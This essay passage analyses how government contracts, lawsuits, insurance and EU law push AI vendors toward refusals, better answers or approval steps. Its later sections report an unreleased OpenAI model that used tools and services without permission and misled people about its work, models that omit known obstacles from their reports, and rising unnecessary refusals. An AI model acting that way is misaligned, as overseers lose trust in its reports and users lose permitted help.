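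In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause to be included in all the department's contracts for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

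Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude couldn't yet carry it out reliably, a warning that a buyer might be expected to welcome. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. That limit protects third parties from the buyer, and the economic models predict that a buyer will resist it. The department rejected both limits because it objected to a vendor having any say over lawful military operations.

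Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position. He argues that if a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on, commanders can't be sure the system will work when they need it. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank allied with the administration, but the worry is normal for a buyer. A hospital would also hesitate to buy equipment whose maker could rule out some legal treatments.

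On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

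On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

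The government's conduct suggests it still wanted the product. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, writing that "we are very close here". In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it. Mythos was good enough at finding software flaws that some agencies set aside their dispute with Anthropic, at least for defensive work.

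### Two courts, two reasons

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC, because Hegseth had used two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the wider ban, and in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's own exclusion. After these rulings, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could shut Claude out of its contracts and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies could use it, and contractors could use it in the rest of their business.

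On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major victory for the company. The law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She added that the department could choose any vendor, so her ruling didn't require it to buy a restricted product.

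On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

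The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which affects what the dispute can show about the market. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court found that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", and noted that it had kept buying from Anthropic through the company's years of advocacy for AI safety. If the appeals court is right, the whole penalty resulted from Anthropic keeping two restrictions, but if Lin is right, Anthropic lost the contract over the restrictions and most of the rest was punishment for arguing in public.

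On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What the refusal cost

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon as the ban took effect, which is what the race models predict, since a vendor that gives up a restriction takes business from one that doesn't. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Not all of OpenAI's staff approved of the deal, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Several technology trade groups also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, perhaps because their members sell to the government under their own terms.

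Consumers moved towards Claude at about the same time, in the months when its app overtook Grok's. Some may have wanted to reward Anthropic for standing up to the government. Others probably first heard of Claude when the president attacked Anthropic, and downloaded it out of curiosity. Monthly shares don't show how many people were in each group, or how many came for a better model.

There is no sign that the designation drove businesses in general away from Anthropic either. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp quadrupled in the year to April 2026, which works out to a gain of about 2.2 percentage points a month. From April to August the share rose by about 2.4 points a month, though by only 0.3 in August. Ramp has revised its method, so the two periods may not be strictly comparable, but there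 is no sign of a surge after April of businesses rewarding Anthropic for its stand.

A hypothetical example shows how small a gain in appeal could make up for losing the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Suppose a vendor earns $10 billion a year from other customers and has half of their market. By the logit formula, a rise of 0.02 in its appeal to those customers would lift its share from 50% to 50.5%, adding $100 million a year. Grok's appeal rose by 0.27 in January alone. If the ban also drove away contractors who supplied 5% of the vendor's revenue, its appeal would have to rise by about 0.1 instead of 0.02.

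The contractors therefore matter more to a vendor's decision than the contract itself. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. The judges were sceptical of the harm to its reputation, noting that its valuation had reportedly climbed above $900 billion since the exclusion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect from all of Anthropic's customers, so it can rise while one group of them leaves.

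Contractors now have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, and the rule is hard to apply. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether the rule covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or software that the same employees use for military and civilian projects. Some contractors will probably drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question, it says. Those companies may have no objection to either of Anthropic's restrictions, and may even prefer a vendor that keeps them, but they would be leaving because of their largest customer's rule.

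## Lawsuits, insurance and withdrawn releases

Companies that build or use AI products limit their losses when they fear a lawsuit, much as a contractor does when it drops Claude for fear of breaking the Pentagon's rule. Legal risk changes a product's settings most directly when the company that would pay for a mistake also controls what the product does, but often those are two different companies.

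### Who pays for a mistake

People harmed by an AI product can sue the vendor, the deployer or a user who misused it. The best-known judgment went against a deployer, Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a relative's death. The chatbot told him to book and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

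In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on conditions in its contract with passengers but never produced the text, so the case doesn't settle how much clearer terms would have protected it. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Since January 2026, California law has barred a similar defence, that an AI acted autonomously.

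A deployer that loses such a case may try to recover the money from its vendor, but vendors' standard business terms tend to cap their liability at about a year's fees and make the customer responsible for checking that an answer is fit to use. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or the last twelve months' payments, whichever is greater. These terms bind only people who accepted them, so they don't stop a stranger from suing over a fake image.

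An invented example shows how the size of a loss affects how much a company lets its chatbot do. A travel agency's chatbot answers 20,000 refund questions a year and wrongly promises money in 100 of them. The agency can leave the chatbot as it is. It can spend $10,000 a year to make the chatbot answer from the agency's refund policy, which prevents 80 of the 100 mistakes. Or it can have the chatbot refuse refund questions and pass them to staff, at $4 each.

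| Cost of each mistake to the agency | Leave the chatbot alone | Improve its answers | Refuse and pass to staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120 | $12,000 | $12,400 | $80,000 |
| $600 | $60,000 | $22,000 | $80,000 |
| $6,000 | $600,000 | $130,000 | $80,000 |

If each mistake costs the agency less than $125, it does best to change nothing. Between $125 and $3,500 it should improve the answers, and above $3,500 it should refuse. More liability therefore improves reliability only up to a point, after which it leads to refusals. Contracts and insurance can change which range applies. For example, if someone else pays four-fifths of a $600 claim, the agency pays only $120 and has no financial reason to fix anything.

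### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed after families sued

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, and seven other plaintiffs followed within months, according to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026).

The family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, that a May 2024 revision required it to stay in the conversation instead, and that OpenAI made the change to keep people engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility. Refusing outright isn't obviously safer, since it can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

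OpenAI's defence relied partly on its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards. The company told the court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* states that the chatbot did not encourage him to seek professional help.

OpenAI changed the product long before any court could rule on the suit. Within about five weeks of the filing, it launched parental controls that let a parent link to a teenager's account, set limits and receive an alert about signs of acute distress. It retrained GPT-5 with advice from clinicians in October 2025. In its own tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met its standard rose from 77% to 91%. In early 2026 OpenAI began estimating users'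 ages and giving a more restricted product to those it judged to be minors.

Regulators and legislators were also applying pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and OpenAI afterwards set up its eight-person committee on users' well-being. Sixteen American states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026, ten of them with specific provisions for minors, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. The sequence shows that a vendor will act on a legal threat before a verdict, but the suit's effect can't be separated from the regulator's.

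Later suits allege that the changes weren't enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that ChatGPT knew his age, that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI offered parental alerts by then, but only to parents who had linked their accounts. The family wants damages and restrictions on children's access until the product's safety is independently verified. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, announced the case on October 16 with two others. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the other two cases blame ChatGPT for episodes of psychosis. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* says the families in San Francisco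 are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, treated the app as a product under product liability law, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The ruling didn't establish that the app caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms.

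Character.AI first built a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. Then, in November 2025, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations and introduced age checks. Its chief executive put minors at less than 10% of its users, so the company gave up a small and dangerous part of its market. OpenAI couldn't do that as easily, because teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and a general assistant that turned them away would send them to a rival.

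### What insurers stopped covering

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, including in a product that the policyholder only sold. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

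In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures outsiders, damages their property, or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes all of this cover when generative AI causes the harm, and a narrower one removes it only for defamation and similar claims. Insurers can choose either or neither, so the wording doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. General liability wouldn't normally cover Air Canada's mistake, since Moffatt lost money but wasn't injured. Companies insure against that kind of error under professional liability policies, which Berkley's exclusion also targeted.

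Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from a chatbot. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and one faulty update causes every loss, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, which premiums based on the average would not cover.

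Other insurers have started to cover what these policies exclude. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls to 85% from the 95% the insurer measured when assessing it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced cover based on that standard in February 2026.

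These products give a deployer a reason to make its agent more reliable, because test results affect what the deployer pays. They could also reward refusals if the insurer measures accuracy carelessly. A chatbot that gets 850 of 1,000 questions right is 85% accurate. If it refuses 100 of the 150 questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the 900 it answers is 94%, though it helps no more customers than before. There are few published figures on how many policies of this kind exist or whether they have paid a claim, so their effect on AI products is still mostly a prediction.

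### European liability and fines

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were careful. A claimant still has to show the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can presume the defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

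A vendor can't use its terms of service to escape this liability, so OpenAI's terms-of-service defence in the Raine case wouldn't be available against similar claims in Europe. The directive also protects vendors that improve their products, since a better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property and data that they don't use purely for work. A family in Raine's position could claim, but Moffatt couldn't, because his loss was purely financial, and neither could a company whose agent deleted its live database. The directive therefore increases vendors' liability for dangerous advice to consumers much more than for accidents with business agents, where contracts still decide who pays. This gives vendors more reason to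 add refusals to consumer chatbots than approval steps to business agents.

Under a different law, the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for banned practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, is 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher. For a vendor with €20 billion in turnover, those ceilings are €600 million and €1.4 billion. The rules for general-purpose models mainly cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks, and they don't set an acceptable refusal rate.

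Lawmakers have postponed the Act's closest equivalent to a permission prompt, a requirement that systems for high-risk uses such as hiring let a person understand, override and stop them. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, and in some cases, mainly AI built into regulated products, until August 2, 2028. Until the relevant date, a vendor selling an agent for such a use in Europe cannot be fined under those rules for giving it too much autonomy.

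### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the unreleased model to work more independently and keep going when blocked. In internal tests, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more prone to mislead people about what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and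 on how it reported its work. Its persistence would have attracted customers, but it also made the model unreliable.

This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. An agent that exceeds its instructions and hides it is a bad product for the person paying, regardless of the law. OpenAI cited its own safety standard, and no law is known to have forced the decision. Legal risk probably favored the same decision, because internal tests that record a fault would be damaging evidence against a company that released the model anyway. Bloomberg and Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* report that after agents reached outside systems without permission during 2026, OpenAI also paused training its most capable models until it had cut off their internet access, and promised affected Australian government agencies support and security funding.

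The gap lasted about seven weeks. On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had stayed on sale in the meantime, so customers only had to wait for an upgrade. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

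OpenAI shelved one model partly because of how it described its work, then released another that was worse in that respect than the version already on sale. Leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra's tests, though the published results don't allow a comparison. But the company's standard evidently allowed some decline in honesty. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause.

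The new models are stricter about what they will help with. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on riskier security requests. OpenAI acknowledged that this blocks some legitimate research into software flaws and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It also cut Astra's price to developers by 20%. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports a slight rise in unnecessary refusals in tests of the GPT-6.2 version made for everyday chat.

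These limits don't have the same effect as keeping a model private. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* notes that just two weeks earlier OpenAI had restricted comparable security capabilities to approved teams, and warns banks to assume that attackers now have them too. The warning overstates what an ordinary customer can get from the model, since the default settings refuse much of this work. But OpenAI now relies on refusals to contain a capability it previously contained by choosing its customers.

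### How far legal risk restrains vendors

Courts have almost never made a vendor pay for harm of this kind. Air Canada, a deployer rather than a vendor, paid only a small sum. Character.AI settled without a finding against it, the cases against OpenAI are undecided, and the lawsuits over Grok's images are at an early stage. Judgments alone would have given vendors little reason to change anything.

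Settlements reflect what a judgment might cost. A verdict against OpenAI could set a pattern for the other suits over the same model, and discovery (when each side must hand over documents) could reveal what the company knew. Settling prevents both, so other vendors learn little about which restrictions a court would have required.

Competition has more influence where nobody can sue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development of a model if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that stopping alone while less careful developers carried on would not make anyone safer.

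Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model keep going for much the same reason. The change also supports Hendrycks's argument, since a developer known for its caution gave up a restriction and cited its rivals. However, the pledge it gave up concerned the development of future models, and the restrictions on how customers could use current ones stayed in place. Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline on the day the new policy took effect, and the company still kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

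Companies can easily drop voluntary pledges because outsiders have little means of enforcing them. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies were largely ineffective, and recommends legislation for chatbots instead. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could slightly change its incentives, because shareholders can sue a public company over misleading statements. The risk of such lawsuits might lead Anthropic to keep its promises or to make fewer of them.

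### Better answers or more refusals

People can sue a vendor over a harmful answer, but hardly anyone sues over a refusal. If ChatGPT declines to discuss a drug and someone goes without useful advice, OpenAI doesn't bear the loss. This difference is the best reason to expect liability to lead to refusals.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her medication. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. No court has ruled on the allegations.

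The family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule, while its guidance on medical advice has less authority. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI could have prevented the death by prohibiting prescription guidance just as firmly. If a court agreed, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse all medication questions, including those from people who only want to know whether to take a pill with food.

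The same allegations also describe a product that worked badly. According to City News Service's summary of the New York Times's findings, Wan expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times, and the chatbot sometimes reassured her. A reliable chatbot would have told her that stopping could be dangerous and that she should call her neurologist. That answer would have been partial compliance, the style that people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked second best, after a full answer.

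OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but many users complained and it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Critics had called GPT-4o too agreeable, but its remaining users liked it partly for that reason. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the model it restored at its subscribers' request.

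Whether a vendor improves its answers or refuses depends partly on its size. IBTimes UK reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Suppose each asks one question, one question in ten is about medication, and every refusal costs OpenAI two cents in lost goodwill. Refusing all 1.56 billion medication questions a year would cost about $31 million. If retraining the model cost $10 million a year and prevented 80% of the expected legal losses, it would be cheaper than either refusing or leaving the model unchanged whenever those losses were between about $13 million and $106 million.

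A vendor with a hundredth of the traffic would lose only about $312,000 by refusing everything, while retraining would still cost $10 million, so it would never retrain, however large the claims. The figures are invented, but the two real companies fit the pattern. OpenAI retrained its model and built ways to identify teenagers, and the much smaller Character.AI closed the feature to them. This could be a coincidence, since Character.AI also had fewer minors to lose and a product that was harder to defend.

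For agents, the equivalent of a refusal is an approval step. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI advises developers to specify which decisions need the user, and suggests telling the model to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. Approval steps can make an agent safer. They also make the developer responsible for choosing where the agent stops, and give the developer a record that the user agreed.

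That record of approvals may protect a company better than it protects the user's files. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and in a dispute over the damage, each approval would have been evidence against the person who gave it. A vendor that replaces permission prompts with an automated check such as auto mode probably prevents more accidents, but it has a harder time blaming the user for the ones that remain.
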